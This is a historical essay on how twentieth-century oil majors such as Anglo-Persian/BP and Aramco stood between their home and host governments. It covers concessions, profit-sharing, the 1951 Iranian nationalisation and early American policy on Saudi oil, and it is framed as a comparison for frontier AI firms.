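# Oil majors and national champions in twentieth-century foreign policy, and what they suggest about frontier AI firms

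## How the oil companies stood between home and host governments

For most of the twentieth century, seven companies handled most of the oil that crossed borders. Five were American, one was British and one was Anglo-Dutch, and they were known as the majors, or the Seven Sisters. They drilled in countries such as Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, and sold much of the oil in Western Europe and Japan, which had hardly any of their own. Each company therefore had to deal with two kinds of government. A company's home state is the country where it is based and whose government claims its loyalty. A host state is a foreign country where it produces and whose government can seize or close its operations there.

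Politicians, prosecutors and historians have long disagreed about whether the oil majors carried out their home governments' foreign policies or ran policies of their own. The same question now comes up about frontier AI firms, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the oil companies left a long record to compare them with. Understanding that record takes some knowledge of the oil business, beginning with the contract under which a company pumped another country's oil.

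### The concession

That contract was the concession, which gave a company the right to find and sell a host state's oil for a long term, often over most of the country, in return for payments. In 1901 the Shah's government signed one with William Knox D'Arcy, a private investor in London. The *D'Arcy Concession* (1901), published in full by Milestone Documents, gave him the exclusive right to look for petroleum in Persia (later Iran) and sell it for sixty years, except in five northern provinces. Persia would receive £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16 per cent of the annual net profits. It could not tax the land or the exports, and it had to protect the staff and the plant. After sixty years the plant would pass to Persia without compensation. Two arbitrators and an umpire would settle any dispute during the term. The British government was not a party to the contract, and the only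 British official whose name appears on it is a vice-consul who certified the signatures.

In 1933 Standard Oil of California obtained a sixty-year concession in eastern Saudi Arabia for £30,000 in gold and a yearly rental of £5,000 in gold (the text is in the Qatar Digital Library's file *Oil: Concessions in Saudi Arabia*). The sums were small because nobody had yet found oil there. Once oil flowed, the host state received a royalty, which is a fixed sum on each barrel or ton, a share of the profits, or both. Time's *Foreign Trade* gives figures for Aramco, the American-owned company that worked the Saudi concession, when it moved from a royalty to a profit share. Aramco made a profit of $180 million in 1950. The old royalty of 34 cents a barrel would have brought the king $60 million, while an equal split of the profit brought him $90 million, or about 51 cents a barrel.

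The host state earned nothing on oil that the company left in the ground, and the company decided how much to pump. Some governments therefore bargained for a minimum output. In 1933, Persia replaced D'Arcy's terms with payments of four shillings a ton and a fifth of net profits, and the company also agreed to extract five million tons a year, according to *Persian Oilfields* (1933), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Dominion.

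Profit-sharing also raised the problem of how to calculate the profit. A major usually sold its crude oil to its own refineries, so there was no market price to use. The companies therefore published a "posted price", which determined host states' taxes and royalties. Suppose a barrel costs 20 cents to produce and the company posts $1.80. The taxable profit is $1.60, and a host state with a half share collects 80 cents. If the company then cuts the posted price by ten cents, the host state loses five cents a barrel, or about $18 million a year on a million barrels a day, even if no customer pays less for petrol. The majors set posted prices unilaterally and guarded that right until 1970 (Stevens, *International Oil Companies*, 2016).

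### The seven companies and their partnerships

Three of the seven were pieces of John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, which the US Supreme Court broke up in 1911 for violating antitrust law. They became Exxon (formerly Standard Oil of New Jersey), Mobil (formerly Socony, then Socony-Vacuum) and Chevron (formerly Standard Oil of California, or Socal). Texaco and Gulf grew out of the Texas oil boom of the 1900s. Royal Dutch-Shell began in 1907 as an alliance between a Dutch and a British firm. BP was called Anglo-Persian from 1909, Anglo-Iranian from 1935 and British Petroleum from 1954, and the British government had held most of its shares since 1914. All seven were among the world's twenty-five largest industrial companies by sales in 1956, according to James Bamberg's volume of BP's history, *British Petroleum and Global Oil 1950–1975*.

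The majors' share of the world's oil depends on what one counts. The economist Edith Penrose put their share of production outside North America and the communist countries at 72 per cent in 1960 and 76 per cent in 1966, figures quoted in the journalist Anthony Sampson's *The Seven Sisters*. Bamberg gives a higher figure for the middle of the century, nearly 90 per cent of crude production in the international industry. Much of the fall after that was due to newcomers, namely state companies from France and Italy and smaller American firms that import controls had shut out of their own market. The majors had always had many more rivals inside the United States. A table in *Squabbling Sisters* (Madureira 2017), which includes American output, puts the seven at about 45 per cent of world crude production in 1947.

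They did not hold their foreign oil separately. By 1950 the four big Middle Eastern concessions had these owners, in Bamberg's figures:

| Concession | Owners (later names) and shares |
|---|---|
| Iran | BP 100% |
| Iraq | BP 23.75%, Shell 23.75%, Compagnie Française des Pétroles 23.75%, Exxon 11.875%, Mobil 11.875%, the businessman Calouste Gulbenkian 5% |
| Kuwait | BP 50%, Gulf 50% |
| Saudi Arabia (Aramco) | Chevron 30%, Texaco 30%, Exxon 30%, Mobil 10% |

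The majors became partners partly because some had too little crude for their refineries and others had too much. In 1947, on Madureira's figures, Mobil's wells produced only 42 per cent of what its refineries could process, while Chevron's produced 122 per cent. A company with too much crude could force its way into new markets and start a price war, or it could take a partner that already had filling stations there. The majors mostly took partners. They also signed long-term supply contracts with one another, such as Gulf's to deliver 275,000 barrels a day to Shell. In 1952 investigators at the US Federal Trade Commission described seven companies working through "layers of jointly owned subsidiaries".

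Two agreements of 1928 went further. At Achnacarry Castle in Scotland, the heads of what became Exxon, Shell and BP agreed to divide the world's markets among themselves, and the other majors soon joined. They also agreed that buyers would pay the Gulf of Mexico price plus freight from there, wherever the tanker had actually loaded. Cheap Middle Eastern oil could then enter a market without lowering the price, and the company that owned it kept the difference. The other agreement, the Red Line Agreement, barred the partners in Iraq from competing with each other anywhere in the former Ottoman Empire.

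Writers on the industry disagree about the purpose of these arrangements. Penrose stressed the restriction of output, while Sampson thought the aim was to keep a common front against the producing countries. Madureira finds more friction among the companies than either, above all from Texaco, Chevron and Gulf, whose low-cost oil gave them reason to undercut the rest. Shared ownership made it harder for a government to steer one of these companies. A British order to BP about Iraqi oil would also have affected its Dutch, French and American partners. A host state that fell out with a company like Exxon faced a firm that could pump more oil elsewhere.

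### Why governments cared

Oil was first of all a military matter. Britain bought a stake in Anglo-Persian chiefly to secure a reliable supply of crude oil, owned by a British company in territory under British influence. In January 1953 the US Departments of State, Defense, and the Interior submitted *Security and International Issues Arising From the Current Situation in Petroleum* to the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy. They reminded the council that petroleum had made up 60 per cent of the tonnage the United States shipped overseas in the Second World War. The country had been a net importer of oil since 1948.

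Then factories and households came to depend on oil as well. In 1950 Western Europe got 77 per cent of its energy from coal and 14 per cent from oil. By 1970 it got 27 per cent from coal and 56 per cent from oil. Japan moved faster, from 5 per cent oil to 70 per cent. Countries had mostly burned coal near where they mined it, but by 1965 some 60 per cent of the world's oil was exported. A dispute in the Persian Gulf could now stop work in Osaka or Lyon.

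Home governments also benefited financially from the companies. A country that imports all its oil must pay for it in foreign currency, which strains its balance of payments, the account of what it pays to foreigners and receives from them. If one of its own companies produces the oil, the profit comes home, and sales to other countries bring in more. Sampson records that the British Foreign Office told the diplomats on its oil desk not to interfere with the companies' commercial policies, because the companies helped the balance of payments so much.

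Countries without an oil major wanted a similar company of their own. The French state set up the Compagnie Française des Pétroles (CFP, later Total) to hold the French share in Iraq, and later built a second group, Elf. Japan backed privately owned Japanese companies that explored for crude, and the Arabian Oil Company became the best known of them. Such firms are national champions, companies that a government creates, partly owns or favours so that the country has its own firm in a strategic industry.

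The host states had the most at stake. Oil was the main source of income in the Middle East, and the three American departments wrote that these countries' economic and political existence depended on the rate and terms of production. In 1953 the companies still decided much of both.

### An invented quarrel

Arden is an imaginary industrial country with no oil. Its one large oil company pumps 400,000 barrels a day in Kesh, a poor country that collects 50 cents on each barrel. This $73 million a year pays for most of what Kesh's government does. Half of Arden's fuel comes from Kesh. The company also has a smaller field in a third country.

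Kesh now threatens one of Arden's allies, and Arden's foreign minister wants the company to halve its output in Kesh until Kesh backs down, which would cost Kesh $100,000 a day. Kesh's ruler learns of this and warns that he will take over the wells on the day output falls. If the company obeys the minister, it may lose its best field. If it refuses, Arden can tax it, prosecute it, or decline to help the next time Kesh threatens it. But Arden cannot press very hard, because it would get no oil from a ruined company. Kesh's ruler is also constrained, because after a seizure he would own wells but no tankers, refineries or filling stations. The company could also pump more from its other field and threaten to sue anyone who bought from him.

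Unlike either government, the company also knows how fast the wells can run. It might cut output by a tenth, tell the minister that this is the best it can do, and tell the ruler that a pump has failed.

### Telling obedience from coincidence

Suppose that output in Kesh does fall by half. We could not tell why from the production figures. The minister may have written to the company and ordered the cut. That would be an instruction, which is a government's specific demand that the company act in a stated way, not a hope or a general policy. Or the minister may have offered something in return, for example a tax rebate or antitrust clearance, which is a government's assurance that it will not prosecute competitors for acting together in a stated matter. In either case the company was an instrument, since it did what its home government wanted because the government directed or induced it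 to.

The company may also have planned to cut output anyway because its storage tanks were full. In that case, it did what the minister wanted without being anyone's instrument. Telling this apart from obedience requires knowing what the company would have done if the minister had said nothing, which is often hard to establish. The best evidence is usually what people inside the company wrote before the government spoke.

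The archives contain some clear government instructions to oil companies. In 1952, when an American grand jury demanded papers from the companies, the British government instructed Anglo-Iranian and other companies' subsidiaries in Britain not to hand over any about business outside the United States without its approval. The Dutch government told Dutch oil companies to supply no documents at all. The three American departments reported both orders, and in each case it is clear who gave the order, to whom, and what counted as compliance.

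Officials often used the word "instrument" more loosely. In the same report the departments called American oil operations "for all practical purposes, instruments of our foreign policy" in the Middle East. They meant that the companies had a useful effect, because oil revenue sustained friendly governments. They also conceded that in many fields the US government had no formal control over what American companies did abroad. The US Senate's Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations (1975), in *Multinational Oil Corporations and U.S. Foreign Policy*, later described the State Department as assuming that company and national interests coincided. If they did, the companies' good behaviour in ordinary times is weak evidence that anyone was directing them. Cases where those interests diverged are much better evidence of whether anyone was.

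Proving that a company defied its home government requires showing that the government wanted something and that the company knew this and acted against it. That is a stricter test than people usually apply. A government may also want two conflicting things at once, so an oil executive who pleased one department could be defying another. While the State Department was calling the companies instruments, the Department of Justice, in *The Grand Jury Investigation of the International Oil Cartel*, called their agreements "private treaties negotiated by private companies" and wanted to prosecute.

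A company that pursues its own course abroad is an independent actor even if its home government has no policy for it to defy. Western governments often preferred to let the oil companies act independently. Sampson describes a State Department content to keep the companies' foreign policy separate from its own, particularly over Israel, and American oil executives who were still welcome in Arab capitals after the 1967 war when American diplomats were not. But he thought the separation was limited, because the companies turned to their home governments when they were in serious trouble, and those governments had sometimes pushed them into a country in the first place.

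## The British government and Anglo-Persian, 1914 to 1954

The British government had a stronger legal hold over Anglo-Persian than any other home state had over an oil major. From 1914 it owned most of the shares, and the directors it appointed could veto any board decision, though they never did. In 1951 Iran took over the company's oilfields and its refinery at Abadan, the largest in the world. People in Britain have argued ever since about whether the company led the government into the disaster.

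### The purchase of 1914

Just before the First World War, the Royal Navy was about to convert its ships from coal to oil. Britain had plenty of coal but hardly any oil, so the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, wanted a source that no foreigner could cut off. Anglo-Persian had struck oil in 1908 but was short of money. A boom in small oil companies had collapsed in 1910, investors considered Persia risky, and the company paid no dividend until 1915.

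In May 1914 the British government bought a little over £2 million of Anglo-Persian's stock to guarantee the navy's supplies (Beck 1974, *The Anglo-Persian Oil Dispute 1932-33*). The Admiralty also got a thirty-year contract for fuel at much reduced prices (Encyclopaedia Iranica, *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*). The contract alone would not have stopped the owners from selling the company to a foreign rival. Officials evidently had this in mind, because they soon told the company that such a sale was among the actions they might veto.

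Morelli (2004), in *The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company 1945-54*, and Kuiken (2014), in *Caught in Transition*, give the government's stake as 51 per cent, while Encyclopaedia Iranica gives 53. The figures probably differ because the company had both preference and ordinary shares, and the percentage depends on which a writer counts. The stake also changed over time, falling to about 48 per cent by 1967 on Kuiken's figures. These differences matter little here, because the government's veto came from the company's articles of association (its internal rules) and did not depend on the exact number of shares.

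### The Bradbury letter

The new articles let the government appoint two directors, either of whom could veto any resolution of the board or its committees. The other directors could appeal a veto to the government (for this purpose, the Treasury and the Admiralty), which had itself appointed the director who cast it.

On 20 May 1914 Sir John Bradbury, a senior Treasury official, wrote to the company to explain how the government meant to use these powers. He refused to limit the veto itself, which he thought would be imprudent and impracticable. But he accepted that the ordinary directors needed some safeguard. The right of appeal, he wrote, would ensure that no veto took effect until the two departments had considered the question. The government would use the veto only on matters of general policy, such as:

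1. the company's activities where they affected foreign, naval or military policy;
2. a sale of the company's business or a change in its status;
3. new exploitation and the sites of wells;
4. sales of crude or fuel oil to foreigners, and exceptional long contracts with anyone else that might endanger deliveries to the Admiralty.

The government would interfere in the ordinary running of the business only as far as these aims required, and it would pay due regard to the company's finances, in which it now had a large stake. Bradbury added that the government was "not prepared to enter into any binding agreement" about the veto. The company could treat the letter as an assurance of how the government would generally act, and could show it to the shareholders.

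Anglo-Persian thus had a promise that it could not enforce. The government's power was also limited, because a veto could stop the board from acting but could not make it act. If the directors voted to sell fuel oil to a foreign navy, a government director could veto the sale, and it would lapse unless the Treasury and the Admiralty overruled him. But if the government wanted the company to build a refinery in Scotland and nobody else on the board favoured it, there would be no resolution to veto. Ministers would have to persuade the directors, pay them, press them by some other means, or use the government's votes as a shareholder to change the board.

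For the next fifteen years, British governments mostly helped the company when it suited British policy and otherwise left it alone. During the war, Britain raised a force in southern Persia to protect the oilfields. Tribesmen had attacked the pipeline with German encouragement, and the company billed Persia £614,000 for the damage and withheld royalties to force payment. Sydney Armitage-Smith, who came from the British Treasury, examined the claim and found the company at fault. The company dropped the claim and paid Persia £1 million. In 1924 the Arab sheikh whose territory included Abadan expected Britain to protect him from Reza Khan, the army officer who was bringing Persia under central control. Britain did not help, and Reza Khan took control of the company's main oil region. Encyclopaedia Iranica's accounts of these two episodes mention no use of the government's veto.

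### Petrol prices in 1929

Bradbury's letter stayed private until British motorists began to complain about the price of petrol. Some critics thought the government, which owned most of Anglo-Persian, should order the company to charge less. On 26 March 1929 the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, refused, and published the letter in Hansard (1929), the official record of Parliament, to explain why. He said the government would use its veto only on matters of general policy, which evidently did not include petrol prices.

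He had also asked officials to check the companies' figures. They found that petrol in Britain cost no more than world prices justified, and that the latest increases did not discriminate against the country. The companies had based their case on prices at the US Gulf of Mexico, and officials confirmed that they had quoted those prices correctly. But under the previous year's Achnacarry agreement, buyers paid the Gulf price wherever the oil came from, so ministers could not learn from this check whether Anglo-Persian could afford to sell Persian oil for less.

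The government had financial reasons not to press the matter. It received dividends from the company and had recently put a duty on petrol. Winston Churchill, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the House that the duty was meant to fall on the consumer. Ministers had not asked the company for anything, and the letter gave them a respectable reason not to, so this is poor evidence that the company could resist them.

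### Cadman and the Shah, 1932 to 1933

Under D'Arcy's concession, Persia received a share of the company's profits, so its income rose and fell with them. It received £1.29 million for 1930, but for 1931, in the Depression, the company offered £307,000. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, the company paid nearly £1 million in British income tax over the same period. Reza Khan, now Reza Shah, wanted the money for a railway across the country.

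Sir John Cadman, the company's chairman, had been negotiating new terms with the Shah's government since 1928. On 27 November 1932 Persia cancelled the concession. Until then, Beck found, the company and the British government had tried to keep the oil talks separate from Britain's other disputes with Persia, over Bahrain and a British naval station on the island of Henjam. The company had kept the Treasury and the Foreign Office informed, and had been glad that they stayed out. In October, however, Cadman had warned the Foreign Office that his board might have to ask for help.

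Two days after the cancellation, company representatives and officials met at the Foreign Office. They agreed that the company should first try to settle the matter itself, and that the government should stay in the background unless Persia used force against the company's property. Foreign Office lawyers meanwhile prepared a case that the cancellation was unlawful. In December Britain took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations, which made it a dispute between states. The two sides then agreed to negotiate directly, and the government handed the matter back to Cadman.

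The British minister in Tehran wanted to send the Shah a memorandum on the company's legal rights to make him more realistic. The Foreign Office preferred to rely on the generous terms it knew the company would offer, according to the India Office Records' *Persia. Annual Reports, 1932–*. Cadman went to Tehran, and when Persian ministers obstructed him, he took the matter directly to the Shah.

Cadman thought he had done very well, and the Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, passed his account on to the Cabinet in the Foreign Office's *Anglo-Persian Relations* (1933). The new concession would run until 1993, about thirty years longer than the old one. It had an arbitration clause that Cadman thought would prevent another cancellation, and he believed there could be no further dispute about accounts. He had also refused to let Persia appoint a director to the board, on which the British government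 had two. Persia gained a guaranteed minimum of £750,000 a year. The company's area shrank to 100,000 square miles, but the company could choose where they were.

Cadman then influenced British diplomacy. The minister in Tehran had suggested that King George V send the Shah a telegram welcoming the settlement and hoping for progress on the other disputes. Simon, the Foreign Secretary, doubted that this was proper, because the dispute had been mainly between Persia and what he called a private English company. Cadman told him that such a message would flatter the Shah intensely, and that the Persians were ready to settle. Simon wrote that this opinion inevitably carried weight with him. The government had used its standing at the League to help the company, and its Foreign Secretary was now taking the chairman's advice on how to handle a foreign ruler, though neither side had given the other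 an order.

### The company's accounts

Cadman was wrong about the accounts. Under D'Arcy's terms, Iran and the company had quarrelled over what counted as profit. The 1933 agreement was supposed to end this by tying Iran's income to simpler quantities. Iran would receive a royalty of four shillings on each ton of oil and a fifth of what the company paid its ordinary shareholders above £671,000 a year. But the four shillings did not rise with the price of oil, and the company's directors decided how much of the profit to pay out to shareholders.

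Abdelrehim and Toms (2017), in *The obsolescing bargain model and oil*, worked through the company's annual reports to see who got what. These are some of their figures:

| Year | Profit before Iran's share (£ million) | Iran | British government | Other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 8.0 | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| 1939 | 6.8 | 41% | 36% | 24% |
| 1945 | 13.8 | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| 1948 | 55.1 | 17% | 64% | 20% |
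| 1950 | 83.6 | 19% | 64% | 16% |

Iran received a larger share of the company's profit in lean years than in good ones. Between 1949 and 1950 the profit grew by £35 million. Iran got £2.5 million of the increase and the British government got £27 million, mostly because taxes on profits had risen after the war.

In 1948 the Iranian government hired Gilbert Gidel, a law professor in Paris, to set out its grievances. His memorandum examined the company's bookkeeping. The company deducted depreciation on its plant, including plant outside Iran that Iran would never own, before calculating its profit. It put large sums into reserves, and Iran could claim a fifth of the general reserve only when the concession ended. It set aside more for taxes, repairs and bad debts, based on its managers' own estimates. A high estimate of next year's repairs would therefore delay a payment to Iran, perhaps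 by decades.

Iran asked to inspect the company's books, and the company refused. It argued that Iran's share depended on the dividend, which was a published figure that nobody could dispute. Abdelrehim and Toms call this a smokescreen, because the managers chose the dividend. They argue that control of the figures, the tankers and the senior technical jobs strengthened the company's bargaining position for some years. One of its negotiators, Neville Gass, had noted that the Iranians had only a very elementary idea of accounts. But by 1948 Iran no longer trusted the company's accounting, so the argument about the dividend could not persuade it.

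The managers were not entirely free to choose the dividend either. The postwar Labour government was holding down wages and wanted companies to hold down dividends too. When Iran pressed for a higher payment, Abdelrehim and Toms report, the Chancellor of the Exchequer directly instructed the company not to raise the dividend. The company obeyed, and for three years after 1947 the dividend stayed the same while profits more than doubled. The instruction had a domestic purpose, but it also held down the Iranian government's income.

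Ali Mansur, who was briefly prime minister of Iran in 1950, believed that the company had built up its reserves on British orders to avoid paying Iran. He was right that the Chancellor had given an order, but it is doubtful that the directors would have paid more without it, because they had their own uses for the money. In 1950 only 24 per cent of the company's capital spending went to Iran, down from 45 per cent in 1946, and retained profits were paying for most of the rest.

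After the Second World War, the government's real power over the company came from controls it could use on any British firm, such as the rationing of scarce steel. In 1947 officials cut the oil industry's steel allocation because so much of it was going abroad, and Anglo-Iranian's planning director complained that the lack of permits was "nullifying" the company's efforts to expand its refineries. But officials kept steel available for refineries in Britain, which would save foreign currency. The oil companies had preferred to refine near the wells. Morelli found that Anglo-Iranian accepted this policy once it calculated that refining in Britain would be profitable.

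The company's planners did not think of themselves as serving the British state. In a 1947 policy paper that Morelli found in the company's archive, they called the position of Iran "paramount", to come first whenever interests conflicted, and classed the "requirements of the British Empire" as secondary. Because executives wrote this for their own use before the crisis, it is good evidence of how they saw the company. It is weaker evidence of what they would do, since a company that put Iran first might have been expected to pay Iran more.

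### From the supplemental agreement to nationalisation

In October 1947 the Majlis, Iran's parliament, passed a law requiring the government to seek better terms. The company offered to talk, and in July 1949 the two sides signed the Supplemental Agreement, which retroactively raised the royalty from four shillings a ton to six. The agreement needed the Majlis's approval, but Iranian governments were afraid to recommend it, and none did until a new prime minister, General Ali Razmara, recommended it in October 1950. By then opposition to it had become a popular cause, led by Mohammad Mossadegh and his allies in the National Front. The parliamentary oil commission rejected the agreement, and Razmara withdrew it.

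By then there was a simple alternative, an equal split of profits. American companies had accepted this in Venezuela, and Aramco did the same in Saudi Arabia at the end of 1950. Roughly four-fifths of Anglo-Iranian's business was in Iran. If the same share of its 1950 profit came from there, an equal split would have given Iran £33 million, twice what it received. This is a rough estimate, since the two sides would have argued over which profits counted.

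Anglo-Iranian told Razmara that it would discuss an equal split only after he had withdrawn the Supplemental Agreement. He did not tell the Majlis or the public about this. An assassin killed him on 7 March 1951, and within days the Majlis voted for nationalisation in principle. The company had been slow, but Iranian politicians and the Foreign Office had also caused some of the delay. A despatch that the British ambassador in Tehran sent on 31 December 1950 reached London on 4 January, but the head of the department responsible for Iran did not see it until 24 January (Beck 2006, *The Lessons of Abadan and Suez for British Foreign Policymakers*).

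On 12 April the head of the Treasury, Sir Edward Bridges, wrote to the company. His letter, which a minister later published in Hansard (1977), was the first formal statement of the relationship since Bradbury's. Bridges recalled the government's financial interest in the company and the importance of its operations to the British economy. He saw no need to amend Bradbury's terms. But he wrote that it was "more than ever necessary" for the company to keep the government in close touch with its general policy, and for the two to consult in good time about anything likely to affect the company's position in Iran or its other concessions.

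A month after the Majlis had voted to nationalise the company's business, the British government, its majority shareholder, was thus asking to be consulted. Bridges did not give an order or threaten a veto. His letter is also hard to reconcile with the Foreign Secretary Herbert Morrison's statement to Parliament on 1 May that the government had been in close touch with the company and with Iran throughout the negotiations (Hansard, 1951). Either ministers had known about the company's terms and let them stand, or Morrison's statement was untrue and they had left a matter that Bridges called vital to the whole sterling area to a board of directors.

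### The government takes over

By the time Morrison spoke, the government was in charge. The Foreign Office's *Persian Oil* (1951) told the Cabinet on 20 April that officials had been in constant talks with the company about a new agreement, and that a British delegation had gone to Washington to seek a common policy with the Americans. With the company's agreement, the British ambassador had proposed to the Iranian prime minister that a new British company run the oilfields, with Iranians on its board and in more of its jobs, and share the profits equally with Iran. But the prime minister resigned before anyone could pursue this, Mossadegh replaced him, and the nationalisation law went through. When a member of Parliament asked what instructions the government had given the company's general manager at Abadan in case the Iranians came to take control, Morrison would say only that he was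 communicating with the ambassador.

In August 1951 the government sent a minister to negotiate, whereas in 1933 it had gone to the League and then let Cadman do the bargaining. Richard Stokes, the Lord Privy Seal, went to Tehran and offered to recognise the principle of nationalisation if a British-run organisation could keep buying large quantities of the oil for twenty-five years. Iran's cabinet rejected the offer. Britain also took the dispute to the International Court of Justice and the UN Security Council, without success.

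The remaining option was force. *A Splutter of Musketry* (Speller, 2003) shows that Morrison, the Minister of Defence and the Chiefs of Staff all continued to press for it. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, preferred to retreat. Britain no longer had the Indian army to draw on, and the Americans, who were fighting in Korea and wanted Iran on their side against the Soviet Union, opposed the use of force. On 3 October 1951 the cruiser HMS *Mauritius* took the last 280 or so British staff from Abadan to Iraq. The government, rather than the company's board, had made the choice between force and retreat.

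Mossadegh now had the wells and the refinery but could sell hardly any oil. The British government froze Iran's sterling and banned exports to the country, and Anglo-Iranian controlled the tankers. The other majors joined the boycott because, as a Shell director said, nationalisation threatened "the whole structure of international trade". Anglo-Iranian had expected to get 69 per cent of its 1950 crude from Iran, yet Morelli finds that world crude prices and supplies changed only slightly during the stoppage. A few outsiders, such as Japan's Idemitsu, broke the boycott but bought too little to save Iran's budget.

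During the boycott, two courts took different views of how separate the company was from the government. In July 1952 the International Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Britain's case against Iran, in effect because the 1933 concession was an agreement between Iran and a foreign company, not a treaty between two states. That December an American judge in Washington rejected a demand for the company's papers in the antitrust investigation, holding that for the purposes of the case the company was "indistinguishable from the government of ...".

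The British government's shareholding only partly explains its authority over Anglo-Persian. Hansard (1952) records that ministers also sent their 1952 order to withhold papers from the American investigators to Esso and other subsidiaries of American companies. Morelli points out that the government held no stake in these firms. Its authority over them came from their presence in Britain.

The deadlock ended in August 1953, when the CIA and MI6 brought about a coup that removed Mossadegh. The following year the company, soon to be called British Petroleum, returned to Iran with a 40 per cent share in a consortium with Shell, CFP and the American majors. Iran's oil remained nationalised in name, and Iran got its equal split of the profits.

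### Who led whom

Many accounts of the crisis blame the company, and above all Sir William Fraser, its chairman since 1941. The most vivid evidence is a private letter that Stokes wrote to Attlee after his mission failed, which *Richard Stokes’ Frank Letter to Clement Attlee* (Norouzi, 2021) reprints. Stokes had asked Fraser for the 1950 balance sheet, and Fraser had refused because he had not yet submitted it to his directors, two of whom represented the government. Fraser thus withheld the company's profits from the minister who had just negotiated on its behalf, treating him much as the company treated Iran.

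Stokes had to rely on hearsay, and his figures are unreliable. He put the 1950 profit at £170 million, twice the figure that Abdelrehim and Toms derive from the accounts, and he calculated three-fifths of this as £68 million instead of £102 million. His main argument does not depend on these figures. He thought Iranian oil was so cheap to produce that an equal split was ungenerous, and that by demanding compensation as well, the British were in effect asking Iran to pay twice. With his letter he enclosed one from the Aga Khan, the Muslim religious leader, who had been in Tehran that winter. The Aga Khan reported that Iranians felt they had been cheated for a whole generation and saw little attraction in an equal split.

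But Stokes also blamed the government. He had no respect for the judgement of the British ambassador, who insisted that nobody could deal with Mossadegh. He also thought it "very mean" to have stopped deliveries from ships already in the Gulf. Attlee, unlike anyone at the company, could have overruled the ambassador.

The Foreign Office's own study of the loss of Abadan supports the case against the company less than one might expect. In the late 1950s the Foreign Office asked Rohan Butler, a historian on its staff, to carry out the study and draw lessons from the loss. He finished his 324-page report in March 1962, and the Foreign Office printed a hundred copies for confidential use. Its successors published the full text only sixty years later, in FCDO Historians' *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51*. Butler did criticise the company, and FCDO Historians' *What the Butler saw* (2022),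 a short account of the report, mentions the complacency he found among both company and government officials. But most of his lessons, as Beck summarises them, concern the government. It had a tiny majority and a dying Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, whose successor was not up to the job. Its departments wanted different things. It had not planned for nationalisation, knew little about the Iranian nationalists, and let the Americans press Britain to give way when it might have persuaded them to press Iran instead.

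Butler worked almost entirely from Foreign Office files. He had no access to the company's archive or to the papers of the Treasury and the Ministry of Fuel and Power, the departments that dealt most closely with the company. He could therefore see the Foreign Office's failings far better than Fraser's, and the fact that he said relatively little about the company does not show that it was blameless. Lord Strang, who had been the Foreign Office's senior official during the crisis, thought the report basically sound but found Butler hard to satisfy, since he treated accepting Iran's proposals as a retreat and rejecting them as a failure to negotiate. Strang blamed much of the trouble on weak direction from ministers. He admitted that from May 1951 he had been thinking mainly about Korea and two British diplomats who had defected to Moscow.

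Marsh (2001), in *HMG, AIOC and the Anglo-Iranian oil crisis*, argues that the government deserves much more of the blame than it usually gets, though he does not excuse the company's policy. He says the government used the company as an instrument of foreign policy, first as a secret partner and in the end as a "sacrificial pawn", while trying to reconcile the company's interests with the fight against communism and the alliance with the United States.

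The evidence supports Marsh for the period after April 1951. Ministers decided what to offer, whether to fight and when to leave, and two governments organised the coup. The company had once had no rivals in Iran and returned as one partner among several, which also fits his description of it as a pawn. But he seems to me to claim too much for the years from 1948 to 1950. The company negotiated the Supplemental Agreement, refused to open its books and waited too long to offer an equal split. Apart from the order about dividends, there is little sign that ministers told it to do any of this. They let it act independently, and its actions added to the anger that led to nationalisation.

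They also had a financial motive for letting it, because a generous settlement with Iran would have come largely out of the Treasury's income. In 1950 the British government took £54 million of the company's profit, and the private shareholders took less than £14 million. Butler's FCDO Historians edition records that Bevin had urged a reform of relations between the government, the company and Iran as early as 1946. In 1951 Bridges left Bradbury's terms unchanged, and the two letters still governed the government's relationship with the company when Edward Heath made his demand on BP in 1973.

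## Aramco and the American majors as channels of United States policy, 1943 to 1954

The United States government, unlike the British government, held no shares in any oil major. In 1943 it tried to buy the company that worked the Saudi concession, but the purchase fell through. Over the next ten years it left Middle Eastern oil to private companies and came to depend on them to keep the king of Saudi Arabia solvent and to bring Iran's oil back to the market.

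### Ickes's bid for the Saudi concession

In 1943 Chevron and Texaco each owned half of the California-Arabian Standard Oil Company, which soon took the name Aramco. The war had curtailed the company's work and stopped the pilgrimage to Mecca, so King Ibn Saud was losing his two main sources of income. The company advanced him $2.9 million in 1940. When he asked for $6 million more the next year, it tried to get the US government to pay. President Roosevelt preferred to let the British support the king. *U.S. Middle East Oil*, an Army War College study (Ralph 1972), reproduces the note in which Roosevelt called Saudi Arabia "a little far field for us".

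Britain paid the Saudi king nearly $34 million between 1941 and 1943, according to American Heritage's *How and Why the United States Got Involved in the Middle East* (1976). Chevron and Texaco began to fear that he would reward Britain by giving their oil concession to the British, and lobbied in Washington for direct American aid to him. In February 1943 Roosevelt declared the defence of Saudi Arabia vital to the defence of the United States, which made the king eligible for lend-lease, the American wartime aid programme. In return, Texaco's chief, W. S. S. Rodgers, offered to set aside a reserve of Saudi oil that American forces could buy at a discount.

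In June the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who expected the forces to run short of oil, proposed that a state corporation buy a controlling interest in the concession. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior and wartime petroleum administrator, wanted the same. Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, thought it would be simpler to contract for a reserve instead, and that this would be less likely to encourage other countries to nationalise their oil. Roosevelt chose the purchase. The government created the Petroleum Reserves Corporation on 30 June, with Ickes as president and the Secretaries of State, War and the Navy as the other directors.

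Ickes first asked for the whole company. When the owners balked, he came down to 70 per cent, then 51, and finally a third, which would have left Chevron and Texaco with a third each. Private managers would have continued to run the fields. He also negotiated over a refinery in Saudi Arabia that would cost about $100 million. He thought the refinery gave him bargaining power, because the owners could not finance it without government help.

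Herbert Feis, the State Department's economic adviser, took part in the talks and said that the oilmen "had gone fishing for a cod and had caught a whale". He gave three reasons for their resistance. The two sides could not agree on a price. The owners and other international companies feared that the government would go on to enter the oil business everywhere. They also thought foreign rulers would be slower to grant concessions to American companies if the American government might turn out to be the real owner.

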